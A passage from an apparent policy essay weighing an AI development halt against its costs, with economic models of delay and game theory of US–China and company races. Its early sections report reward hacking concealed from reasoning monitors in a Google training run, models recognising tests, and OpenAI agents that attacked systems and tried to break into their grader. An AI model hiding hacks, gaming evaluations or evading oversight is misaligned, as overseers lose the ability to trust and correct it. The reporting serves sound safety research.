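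Scher and colleagues reply, in effect, that access is not the same as understanding. Interpretability researchers can sometimes find and activate a pattern inside a model that corresponds to a certain kind of input. But in 2025 nobody could say with any certainty why a model had made a particular choice, or what it would do in a situation unlike those in its training.

An experiment that Google reported in October 2026 shows how training can make reward hacking harder to detect. Reward hacking means exploiting a loophole in the scoring instead of doing the task, and people look for signs of it in the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Google examined a small training run, separate from its products, in which training had put pressure on this written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety &amp; Security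 Report* (2026). Words connected with hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of cases in which the model hacked without mentioning it rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from training, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

If the 26% increase reflects the actual amount of hacking, then for every 100 hacks at the start, there were 126 by the end. Silent hacks quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80.

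The model learned to avoid the words that training penalised, so it did not trick gradient descent. But people wanted it to stop hacking, and the words were only a sign of hacking. Belrose's argument therefore holds for behaviour that developers can measure and penalise directly, but not for a hidden plan that they can detect only through its symptoms. Developers can avoid this mistake by not penalising the reasoning and keeping it as a warning system. Martin places this kind of problem in the middle of the scale. One small run can't show what a superintelligence would do, and a superintelligence might not reason in readable words.

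Some researchers are trying to explain how training produces such behaviour. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* traces much of Gemini's safety behaviour to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, so Google's developers know where a change would have most effect. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures during reinforcement learning make a given trait more common, and tests it in several training set-ups. A world at level 8 would need a theory that predicts what a system will learn, and this is the closest of the recent results. The work is at an early stage, and Apollo says that qualitative arguments still dominate the subject. A theory that explains the models it was tested on could also fail on much stronger ones.

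### When models notice the test

Stronger models give researchers more relevant failures to study, but they may also make the evidence less reliable, because a model that recognises a test can behave well only until the test ends. Developers already measure this. The alignment tests in *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* score how often a model seems aware that it is being evaluated, as well as how often it makes the wrong decision. Chen and colleagues rejected any training method that made their larger models more aware of being tested, because a better score might then mean only that the model had learned to recognise the test.

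A model can detect a test from small clues. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI that, while doing research, puts the words "scheming test" in a filename that the model being tested can read. They add that models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from details that a human reviewer would not think to check. As models get better at noticing such clues, testers need more realistic tests to learn as much as before. The feedback loop that Belrose wanted to protect could therefore weaken as AI improves, even without a pause.

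Developers can also miss an ability because nobody has thought to test for it. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which could help a model hide its intentions. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures this ability did not exist yet.

The most prominent failure outside the laboratory in 2026 was the attack by OpenAI's agents known as the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. The agents also tried to break into the system that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei thinks a more capable group of agents that was no better aligned could have caused a catastrophe.

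The incident is good evidence that current methods do not reliably control agents, and that the problem isn't confined to artificial tests. Amodei says that less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The incident is weaker evidence that alignment is at levels 8 to 10, because people noticed the behaviour, investigated it and could learn from it, and they would not get that chance at the highest levels of difficulty. A few years without incidents would not show that alignment was easy either, because a system waiting for a better opportunity would also cause none.

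### Whether twenty years of ordinary progress is enough

Whether two decades without a halt are enough depends on how much researchers learn about safety with each step in capability, especially the last few.

Whether a 25-year timeline to transformative AI leaves enough time to solve alignment depends on how progress is spread over it. Suppose researchers can learn half of what they need from models built in the first 24 years, and the other half only from models built in the final year. A twenty-year halt at the start would extend a period that was already long enough, while a two-year halt near the end would triple the time available for the second half. If the final stage took eight of the 25 years instead of one, researchers might not need a halt at all.

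There are two reasons to expect safety knowledge to fall behind in the final stage. The first is measurement. Developers can test how capable a model is and adjust its training, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment researchers can't measure what they care about so directly. The second is the length of experiments. Chen and colleagues say their agents made quick progress because each experiment took half an hour. More serious failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, and researchers might need many such runs to see one failure reliably. Alignment would then still improve, but more slowly than capability.

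AI that speeds up AI research could widen the gap. Amodei believes this speedup has been strong since about the summer of 2026, but Google reported in October that AI was automating some parts of AI research without significantly accelerating the whole process. The companies may be at different stages. Either way, AI currently helps alignment research mostly with measurable failures, so work on unmeasured failures would fall behind first.

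Slowing down the final stage is possible but difficult. Amodei has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that even applying this wait to every small improvement from January 2027 would delay AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by only about 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland and colleagues don't think anyone is just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. If they are right, a one-year final stage would need to become several times longer, which is far more time than a short waiting period would add.

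One clear advantage of a long timeline is that people can spend decades building good tests, without waiting for the final models. Anthropic found that these tests are increasingly what researchers lack. Chen and colleagues suggest several kinds, including realistic tests that a system builds from a few examples of a new failure. Twenty years of this work would let researchers make much better use of their time with the strongest models, though it would not replace that time.

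Twenty years of ordinary progress is therefore probably enough for a slow problem of moderate size, if people fund the research. It is not enough for a model-dependent problem if the last stage is short. If the problem is unsolvable, the twenty years are useful only if they give people time to find that out.

### Observations that would tell the cases apart

The most useful test is whether knowledge from one generation of models holds for the next. Before a company trains a new model, researchers could write down how they expect it to fail and which methods should prevent this, then compare their predictions with what happens. Chen and colleagues propose a similar approach, in which an AI forecaster learns from earlier generations to predict the next one's failures.

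If theories developed on old or small models keep making correct predictions through several large increases in capability, alignment is probably slow and not model-dependent. Researchers could then make good use of a halt at almost any time. The finding that some methods still work on models 4.7 times as large is slight evidence for this, but all the models involved were far weaker than the ones that matter.

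If the predictions are repeatedly wrong, but researchers understand and fix each new failure soon after they get access to the model that has it, alignment looks model-dependent. The history since GPT-4 fits this pattern better, because in 2023 researchers could not have studied many of the failures they study now. Under this pattern, the time from discovering a failure to fixing it should also stay roughly constant. If that time grows with every generation while the time between generations shrinks, developers are approaching the point where they should stop.

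An unsolvable alignment problem would at first look like a model-dependent one. Fixes would work for a while and then fail, and each would take longer to find than the last. This could also happen because deep learning is the wrong method, so the same pattern in several quite different kinds of AI would be stronger evidence that alignment is impossible. A mathematical proof that no method can align a system above some level of ability would be stronger still, provided its assumptions matched the systems people wanted to build. Without such a proof, governments could become more confident that alignment was impossible but never certain.

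These observations can mislead if the models are deceiving the people who test them. Researchers can partly guard against this by building models with hidden goals and giving them to a second team that doesn't know what the goals are. If the second team finds fewer of the goals as the models become more capable, good results on ordinary models should count for less as evidence, whichever case they seem to support. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a related check for AIs that do research, which is to test them on problems that people have solved but the AI has not seen, so that the right answer is known. Neither check works beyond human ability, because the people setting the test might not be able to hide a goal well enough or know the answer themselves.

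## What delay costs and what it saves

A halt to AI development would deprive people of any benefits better AI would have brought in the meantime, such as new medicines, faster science and higher incomes. It would also postpone safe superintelligence, if developers can ever build it, so some people who would otherwise have lived to see it would die first.

How long a halt postpones advanced AI depends only on the halt's length, but the benefits people lose in the meantime depend on when it begins. A 20-year halt starting now would leave people with the AI of 2026 until 2046, while one starting in 20 years would give them two decades of improvements first.

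### What people would keep

Under a treaty like MIRI's, people would keep today's AI services and AI built for particular purposes. These already help a good deal, since the models tested in 2026 could complete most software tasks and about half of research tasks when given full instructions. But people would go without the stronger models that might do the rest of the research.

The loss in medicine is harder to judge. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. His forecast presumably depends on AI continuing to improve. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that many new treatments must pass long clinical trials and then spread around the world before they can affect average death rates. Drugs that existing AI had helped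 to find would continue through their trials during a halt, so few lives might be lost in its first few years. The loss would grow later, when drugs that only stronger models could find would otherwise have entered trials.

Developers could also keep improving some kinds of AI. Aguirre proposes giving up systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and getting many of the same benefits from "tool AI". Carlsmith expects people to lose more this way than its supporters hope.

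### Bostrom's case for short delays

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure their diseases and reverse ageing. His analysis counts only the interests of people alive now and leaves future generations for later work.

He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, which is how long people would live on average if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence at once has a chance x of killing everyone, it gives each person an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

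People can also wait while safety research reduces the risk. In Bostrom's model, they die at a yearly rate m₀ of 2.5% before the launch and m₁ of about 0.07% after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀, and research lowers it at a continuous rate r. The wait that gives living people the most expected years of life is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or no wait at all if this is negative. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists the results for many combinations, including these:

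| Share of the risk that research removes each year | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% | Starting risk 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |

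The longest waits come from fairly slow research, because fast research soon lowers the risk enough to launch, and research that makes no progress gives people no reason to wait. The formula also implies that, whenever waiting is worthwhile, people should launch at the same level of risk, however high the risk was at the start. If research removes 10% of the risk a year, that level is about 19%.

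Bostrom then adds a 3% yearly discount on future years of life, a better quality of life after superintelligence, and people's reluctance to gamble with the life they have. These additions change the best wait little when research is fast but a lot when it is slow. With a starting risk of 80% and research that removes 1% of it a year, the best wait is 14 years in the simple model and 76 with discounting. It falls to 27 if life after superintelligence is also twice as good, and adding some aversion to gambling raises it to 32. Bostrom concludes that delays should generally be short, with the main exception being when alignment is hard and research is slow.

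A more elaborate version separates the years before anyone can build such a system from a pause just before its release. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once researchers can study the finished system. He assumes they then reduce the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. If the system takes 20 years to arrive and research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year until then, the best pause is 11 months for a starting risk of 50%. For a starting risk of 99%, it is only 1.3 years, because two decades of research have already reduced that risk to about 35%.

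If alignment is model-dependent, research might achieve almost nothing in those 20 years. The situation would then be roughly the one Bostrom models for a system that exists today, where the best pause is 6.3 years if the risk is 80% or more.

The same model also provides an argument against an early halt. If people could change the length of the initial 20-year period, they should usually shorten it to reach the windfall sooner. Even with a starting risk of 95%, they should launch ten years earlier than they otherwise would. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that the speed of development is harder to influence than the final pause, and that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. A clumsy pause could, for example, cause a recession or become permanent.

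### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith thinks that a yearly death rate of 2.5% is much too high. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, which is 0.75%. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day gives nearly the same rate, whereas 2.5% would mean 200 million deaths a year. If Bostrom's formula uses 0.75% instead, with a starting risk of 50% and research that cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best wait rises from 9 years to 20, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to 6%.

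For a long delay, however, an annual death rate of 0.75% is too low. If the rate stayed constant, the average person would live another 133 years. It is low today because much of the world's population is young, and it will rise as the people now alive age. Carlsmith's figure therefore suits a delay of a few years, but over several decades the right figure moves towards Bostrom's.

Carlsmith also considers it a "morally glaring omission" to ignore future people. For humanity as a whole, the equivalent of the death rate is the yearly chance that some other catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or nuclear war, permanently ruins humanity's future. Carlsmith rounds Ord's estimate of 6% over a century up to 10%, or about 0.1% a year. He concludes that another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of misalignment by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He expects this to be easy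 for years, though perhaps not for decades.

Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that very long delays can be best for humanity if they reduce existential risk. McAleese (2022) writes in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delay tends to reduce total risk if AI is dangerous compared with all other existential risks combined, and tends to increase it otherwise. If alignment is hard, AI would easily meet this condition at Carlsmith's figure of 0.1% a year. But governments seldom give much weight to the distant future, so Bostrom's narrower view may be closer to how they would decide.

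Living people may not want what Bostrom's model assumes. Carlsmith points out that if they did, they would organise their lives around surviving until superintelligence arrived, and they don't. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls Bostrom's position "abhorrent". Haggstrom, who is 58, has more to lose from delay than most people, but worries about dying in an AI catastrophe before 65.

Carlsmith also warns supporters of a moratorium that if other dangers continue during it, waiting for the last small improvement in AI safety could increase the total risk. Some supporters argue for a moratorium even if the risk from AI is 1% or less, or want to keep it until there is something like a formal proof of safety.

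### A break-even rule

A simple rule, offered here only as an illustration, shows how these numbers fit together. Let p be the chance that launching superintelligence now would end in catastrophe, m the yearly death rate, and d the amount by which another year of research would reduce p. If developers launch now, a living person has a chance of 1 − p of reaching safe superintelligence. If developers wait, the person has to survive the year and then the launch. Waiting is better if

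(1 − m)(1 − p + d) > 1 − p

Because m is small, this is very nearly the same as d > m(1 − p).

If m is 0.75% and p is 90%, research has to reduce p by more than 0.075 percentage points a year. If p is 20%, it has to reduce p by more than 0.6 points. The requirement is lower when the danger is greater, because most of the people who die during the wait would not have reached safe superintelligence anyway. The table gives the yearly fall in p, in percentage points, that makes another year worthwhile:

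| Chance of catastrophe (p) | Living person, death rate 0.75% | Living person, death rate 2.5% | Humanity, other catastrophes 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0075 | 0.025 | 0.001 |
| 90% | 0.075 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.375 | 1.25 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2 | 0.08 |

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, derived the same kind of condition for humanity as a whole, and was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble. Binder also warned that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even greater risks. The table shows why, since an individual loses at least 7.5 times as much from a year's wait as humanity does.

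The rule counts only the chance of reaching safe superintelligence. It leaves out the ordinary years people enjoy while they wait, which would favour delay, and the benefits of better AI before superintelligence, which would favour continuing. It also treats m as fixed, although medical progress could lower it and AI-designed weapons could raise it.

Looking only one year ahead can also mislead badly. Suppose that p stays at 90% for 19 years and that a discovery in the twentieth year cuts it to 10%. Under the rule, waiting another year isn't worthwhile in any of the first 19 years. But even at Bostrom's death rate of 2.5%, waiting the full 20 years gives a living person a 54% chance of reaching safe superintelligence, compared with 10% from launching now. If alignment depends on a theory that is useful only when complete, people have to judge the delay as a whole.

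### Cheap if research progresses, useless if it doesn't

At difficulty levels 8 and 9, p would be very high for any launch in the near future, so waiting would sacrifice little. If p is 99%, a year's delay reduces a living person's chance of reaching safe superintelligence by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, and almost any research progress makes up for that. Amodei hopes that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. If that hope is even slightly justified, the delay is worthwhile.

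If research makes no progress, waiting doesn't bring safe superintelligence any closer, but it can still keep people alive. On Bostrom's figures, people live an average of 14 more years if superintelligence is launched at a 99% risk, and 40 more if it is never launched. At level 10 there is no safe superintelligence to postpone, so a halt lets people live out their ordinary lives, and they lose only the benefits of weaker AI.

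In Bostrom's simple model, launching at once is best even if the risk is 95% and nobody can reduce it, because a 5% chance of 1,400 years of life is worth 70 years on average. This result depends on valuing a year of life many centuries from now as much as next year. With a 3% discount rate and no improvement in the quality of life, never launching is best even at a risk of 50%.

Developers also need to know whether p has fallen. Bostrom considers a policy of repeated safety tests in which a system's chance of failing each test equals its true risk of causing catastrophe. A system with a 90% risk would then fail nine tests out of ten. If alignment is hard, a deceptive system might pass them all, and people could end the delay even though p had not fallen.

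### Growth against risk

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, studies how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In one example, an AI raises growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance of causing extinction in each year of use. People should use it as long as the growth rate divided by the yearly risk is greater than the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. Growth divided by risk is 10, so people should start using the AI and stop when rising incomes have pushed the value of a year of life up to 10 times yearly consumption. If the yearly risk were 2%, the ratio would be 5, and they should never start.

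How long people should use the AI before stopping depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If every doubling of income improves their lives by the same amount, they should use it for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra money loses its value faster, as many economists assume, they should stop after 4.5 years, with a total extinction risk of 4%. Under this second assumption, even infinite consumption would justify a one-time extinction risk of only about 7%.

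Longer lives justify a bigger risk, because extra years don't lose their value as people grow richer. If the AI also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the acceptable one-time risk rises from 5% to 29%. So the high risks Bostrom accepts depend mainly on life extension. Even 29% is far below what the risk would be if alignment is hard.

One of Jones's results seems to contradict Carlsmith's view that caring about future generations favours delay. Jones finds that a risk of up to 91% can be acceptable if people give the future much more weight and AI halves the death rate. But this compares using the AI now with never using it, which would leave every later generation with shorter lives. A temporary halt would deprive far fewer people of those extra years. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Houlden (2024),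 in *The AI Dilemma*, extended the model to include pauses, and a 2025 correction to the code showed that some pauses are worthwhile.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) consider how quickly a new technology should spread if some of its harms are irreversible. They give the example of language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it became clear that they harmed learning. In their main numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the technology will cause a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to appear. If 20 years pass without one, that chance falls to about 8%. The best policy is to spread the technology through the economy over about 40 years. If the technology increases growth more, the best policy is to spread it over almost 60 years, because a more powerful technology can also do more damage.

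This assumes that people learn about the danger just as quickly if they hardly use the technology. Gans finds in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that if people learn by using AI, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals the harms sooner. Neither assumption works well for superintelligence when alignment is hard. A decade without harm is no evidence of safety if nobody has built the dangerous system, and learning from use doesn't help if the first failure is fatal. Both models apply better to the use of existing AI in schools and businesses than to a halt on frontier development.

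### When advanced AI is decades away

When superintelligence is far off, more of the loss from an early halt comes from the benefits AI would have brought before then. Acemoglu and Lensman cite a forecast that AI and other automation could add between 0.6 and 3.6 percentage points to yearly American growth until 2040. Suppose that continued progress in AI would raise growth from 2% to 4%, and that existing AI alone would raise it to 3%. Over 20 years, a halt starting now would cost each person about 3.3 times today's average yearly income.

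Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. The halt would therefore have to reduce each person's risk of death by about three percentage points to make up for the lost income. If alignment is hard, a well-timed halt could easily do this. But supporters of an early halt also have to show that it would do better than a late one. With the same growth figures, a 20-year halt starting in year 20 would leave people richer throughout the next four decades than one starting now.

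Governments can also pay for work that reduces the risk from AI without delaying its development. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on this is worthwhile in most of the cases considered, even if future generations are given no weight. If advanced AI is far off, this spending would have decades to produce results before anyone had to decide whether to halt development.

Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. This matters less if superintelligence is 25 years away. A 75-year-old would be 100 by then and would probably not live to see it under either policy, but could benefit from better medicine in the next ten years. A 40-year-old would be 65 without a 20-year halt and 85 with one, so most of the loss from the halt would fall on middle-aged people. A five-year-old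 would be 30 or 50, and probably alive either way.

A long timeline also gives medicine more time to improve before superintelligence arrives. In one of Bostrom's examples, people become confident that new treatments will slow age-related decline by 90% within five years. Fewer of them would then die during a 50-year wait for superintelligence than during a ten-year wait at today's death rates. If AI helps produce such treatments, developing it further now would make a long halt later much less harmful to the people alive at the time.

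## Whether rival states and companies would cooperate

A moratorium works only if every leading developer stops, and cooperative development only if they all follow rules that slow them down. Under either policy, a country or company might gain by breaking the rules while its rivals follow them. How strong this temptation is depends on what each side expects to happen if it develops advanced AI first, though many critics of a moratorium think the temptation rules one out.

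### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both kept it. The prospects for cooperation are better in a stag hunt, where two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each does better hunting the stag if the other will, and hunting a hare otherwise.

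Carlsmith argues that the race to superintelligence may be closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, as people often describe it. In his example, a government sees a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, a 60% chance if its rival does, and an eventual 10% chance if neither rushes. If people survive, the winner of a race shapes the world order, while if neither side rushed, the order is somewhere between what the two sides want.

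If the government values extinction at 0 and a world order led by its own country at 1, rushing while the rival holds back is worth 0.5. Holding back as well is worth 0.9 times the value of the shared order, so it is better if the government values that order at more than about 0.56. If the rival rushes, the government should rush too, because finishing first lowers the risk and leads to an order it prefers.

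To fill in the rest of the example, suppose that an order led by the rival is worth 0.5 and a shared one 0.75, and that each side is equally likely to finish first if both rush. The government's choices are then worth:

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Government holds back** | 0.675 | 0.2 |
| **Government rushes** | 0.5 | 0.35 |

If the rival sees things the same way, the two stable outcomes are that both hold back or that both rush. On these figures, the government should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 46% likely to do the same. Carlsmith warns that distrust can therefore be self-fulfilling. A government that announces its rival is bound to cheat gives the rival a reason to rush.

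More hostile governments would face a real prisoner's dilemma. If each side sees a world led by its rival as being as bad as extinction, and values a shared order at 0.5, then holding back together is worth 0.45 to each. Rushing while the other holds back is worth 0.5, so each is tempted to cheat, and they end up in a race worth only 0.25 to each.

The incentives can also favor restraint more strongly than in a stag hunt. Carlsmith points out that a second rushed system may add to the danger from the first. If both countries build superintelligence and the two systems' risks of failure are independent, people have only a 20% chance of surviving both. Joining the race is then worth 0.15 to a country, less than the 0.2 it gets by letting its rival race alone, and the only stable outcome is for both to hold back.

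If alignment is hard, cooperation requires much less trust. Suppose the chance of extinction is 95% if either side rushes, whoever finishes first, and 50% if neither does. A government that rushes gains about 0.01 if its rival is also rushing, but loses more than 0.3 if the rival would have held back. It should therefore hold back if there is even a 4% chance that the rival will do the same. But this applies only to governments that believe alignment is hard. Carlsmith's main worry about the stag hunt comparison is that at least one important player may think the danger isn't real and would rush whatever anyone else did.

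### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a catastrophe would have to be for self-interested states to stop racing. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper answers critics such as the American Enterprise Institute, which argued that an American halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

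Their model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each chooses once whether to race or pause. If the winner keeps control of its system, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if W is 1. If the winner loses control, both states get −C. A state that races and wins is assumed to have a 15% chance of losing control, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and a state that pauses is assumed to have no chance of losing control.

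Racing makes a state more likely to win, but it helps less when there is more uncertainty (σ) about what it would take to build superintelligence. If two states are evenly matched and σ is 0.1, a state that races against a pausing rival has an 82% chance of winning instead of 50%. If σ is 0.2, luck matters more and the chance is 68%.

A state should pause alongside a rival that pauses if

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1

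and should pause even if the rival races if

C ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × L − 1

Here s is the chance that a racing state keeps control if it wins (0.85), L is the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and B is (1 − s)/σ, the advantage from racing. For evenly matched states, the formulas give these minimum values of C:

| Conditions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
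|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1), σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7), σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all (W = 1), σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Under the conditions in the top row, both states race if C is below 1.6 and both pause if C is above 8.9. Between these values they are in a stag hunt, and the outcome depends on whether each trusts the other to pause.

These values of C are easier to judge on a scale where catastrophe is worth 0 and victory is worth 1. When the winner takes all, a C of 1.6 means that safe defeat is worth about 0.61, and a C of 8.9 means that it is worth 0.9. At the lower value, a government should join a mutual pause if it thinks that living under its rival's supremacy would be at least 61% of the way from extinction to victory. Many citizens would probably rate it that highly, but leaders who have spent their careers competing with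 the other country may not.

An uneven race is harder to stop. If the frontrunner would have a 95% chance of winning on equal terms, it should pause whatever the laggard does, because it can probably win without taking risks. But the laggard should keep racing unless C is above about 3.9, because taking risks is its best chance of catching up. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". A country that builds a large lead so that it can be careful may therefore make its rival less careful.

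In the model, a state that pauses can still win, so the "pause" is more like slow and perfectly safe development than an enforced halt. Assuming that a pausing state can win is reasonable if alignment takes time, but not if alignment is impossible. In that case neither side could win safely, and a state that understood this would have little reason to race.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. States in their model choose only once, know who is ahead, agree on how bad a catastrophe would be, and can't choose a middle course such as continuing with more safety work. The race also ends as soon as one of them builds superintelligence. A third competitor would probably make restraint harder, and a president facing re-election may not do what is best for the country in the long run. Uncertainty about who is ahead would probably make restraint easier, so rivals could make restraint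 harder by opening their laboratories to each other. Inspectors might reduce this problem by reporting whether a developer is keeping the rules without revealing how far it has got.

The authors also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger. Their evidence includes President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit a few days later, and the network of government safety institutes that followed in 2024. Most of this evidence predates Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025, when he revoked Biden's order. These events show that a government can come to take the danger more seriously within a year, and that its successor can quickly change course.

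### What companies have done under competition

Companies in the same country face similar temptations, but their government can make them all follow the same rules. Carlsmith is therefore more hopeful about restraint within countries than between them. He thinks the law should bar a company from proceeding with dangerous development until a neutral third party certifies that it has met clear safety standards. He also thinks the company's safety case should be at least as detailed as those that regulators demand for nuclear power and commercial flight. He says this is far more than AI companies have to do now.

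Companies have a mixed record of keeping voluntary commitments. Anthropic kept an expensive one in May 2025 when it strengthened its safeguards, which let it keep competing. But in February 2026 it dropped its implied commitment to pause even if its competitors continued.

This is what a sensible player in a stag hunt would do, since holding back while the other side rushes gives the worst result in the table. Carlsmith lists reasons why a developer might drop out anyway. It may refuse to risk destroying humanity even if somebody else will, hope to ease the pressure on others, or want to act as it thinks everyone in its position should. It could still publish safety research after dropping out, but the companies still racing would be just as dangerous as before.

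Anthropic's decision therefore doesn't show that it would refuse a joint halt. Karnofsky still prefers a joint halt to pressing on with high-risk systems. Outsiders can't easily test such statements, because until everyone stops, a company that would join a halt and a company that never would both keep developing.

In September 2026 leaders of several companies said publicly that they wanted to slow down together. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, lists leaders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among the supporters, and reports that Trump and his allies dismissed their concerns as exaggerated or self-serving. The leaders' statements make it more likely that the companies are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to slow down if the others do, but the companies risk little by making such statements while the government opposes a slowdown.

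Competition law makes it risky for companies to promise each other "we will slow down if you do", which is the promise that would help most. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict trade, and an agreement to delay better products can look like a cartel even if its purpose is safety. Each company may slow down on its own, and all of them may follow a law that requires it. They can also share safety research fairly easily. Legislation or an official exemption would make a binding agreement on a common pace much less legally risky.

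At the time of his September summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, Trump did not seem inclined to offer either. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Trump said he would "leave it exactly where it is" on regulating advanced AI and described the Department of Justice as the main guardrail. That department also enforces antitrust law, so companies would need its approval, or at least its tolerance, before they could safely agree to slow down.

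Outside evaluators can provide some of the assurance that companies need to cooperate in a stag hunt. If every company admitted them, each could learn whether its competitors were following the rules without relying on their announcements. Anthropic has promised evaluators permanent access, which reassures its competitors but doesn't show Anthropic what those competitors are doing. Britain has since offered developers independent tests by its AI Security Institute, a government body. Such arrangements are useful for cooperative development even if no halt follows, but they remain weak as long as a company can limit what evaluators see or end their access when the findings hurt its business.

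### Washington and Beijing

Trump rejected the September calls within a day. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that he accepted that some regulation was needed but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" raising "things that won't happen". He wanted the United States to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins", and he thought winning would itself help deal with the risks.

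Suppose that a government puts the three chances of extinction in Carlsmith's example at 5%, 6% and 1%, instead of 50%, 60% and 10%, and thinks it has a 70% chance of finishing first. With the other values unchanged, a joint halt is worth 0.74 to this government and racing is worth 0.81. The race is then not a stag hunt, because the government would turn down a joint halt even if it were certain that its rival would comply. Stronger evidence of danger might change its mind, and losing its lead would, but better inspections would not.

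Beijing objected more to the terms of Amodei's proposal than to cooperation itself. He had argued in one essay for both a global slowdown and continued restrictions on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson said that all parties should work together on AI and condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". A few days earlier, American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of copying the abilities of American models on a large scale. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said that the United States wanted a monopoly.

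Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that Beijing would ask what cooperation on safety could look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. Chip controls widen the American lead. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a wider lead makes it safer for the leader to slow down but gives the laggard more reason to take risks. If the controls also convince China that the winner will use its position against the loser, they raise W, which makes a moratorium less attractive to China at any level of danger. The United States could offer to relax the controls in exchange for inspections, but it would give up the lead that makes slowing down safer.

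Later that month Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed on two modest steps: a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in or by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' accounts. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" only because Trump prefers that term for AI in general, and the Chinese text uses "AI". The name is therefore no sign that the governments are negotiating about superintelligence in particular.

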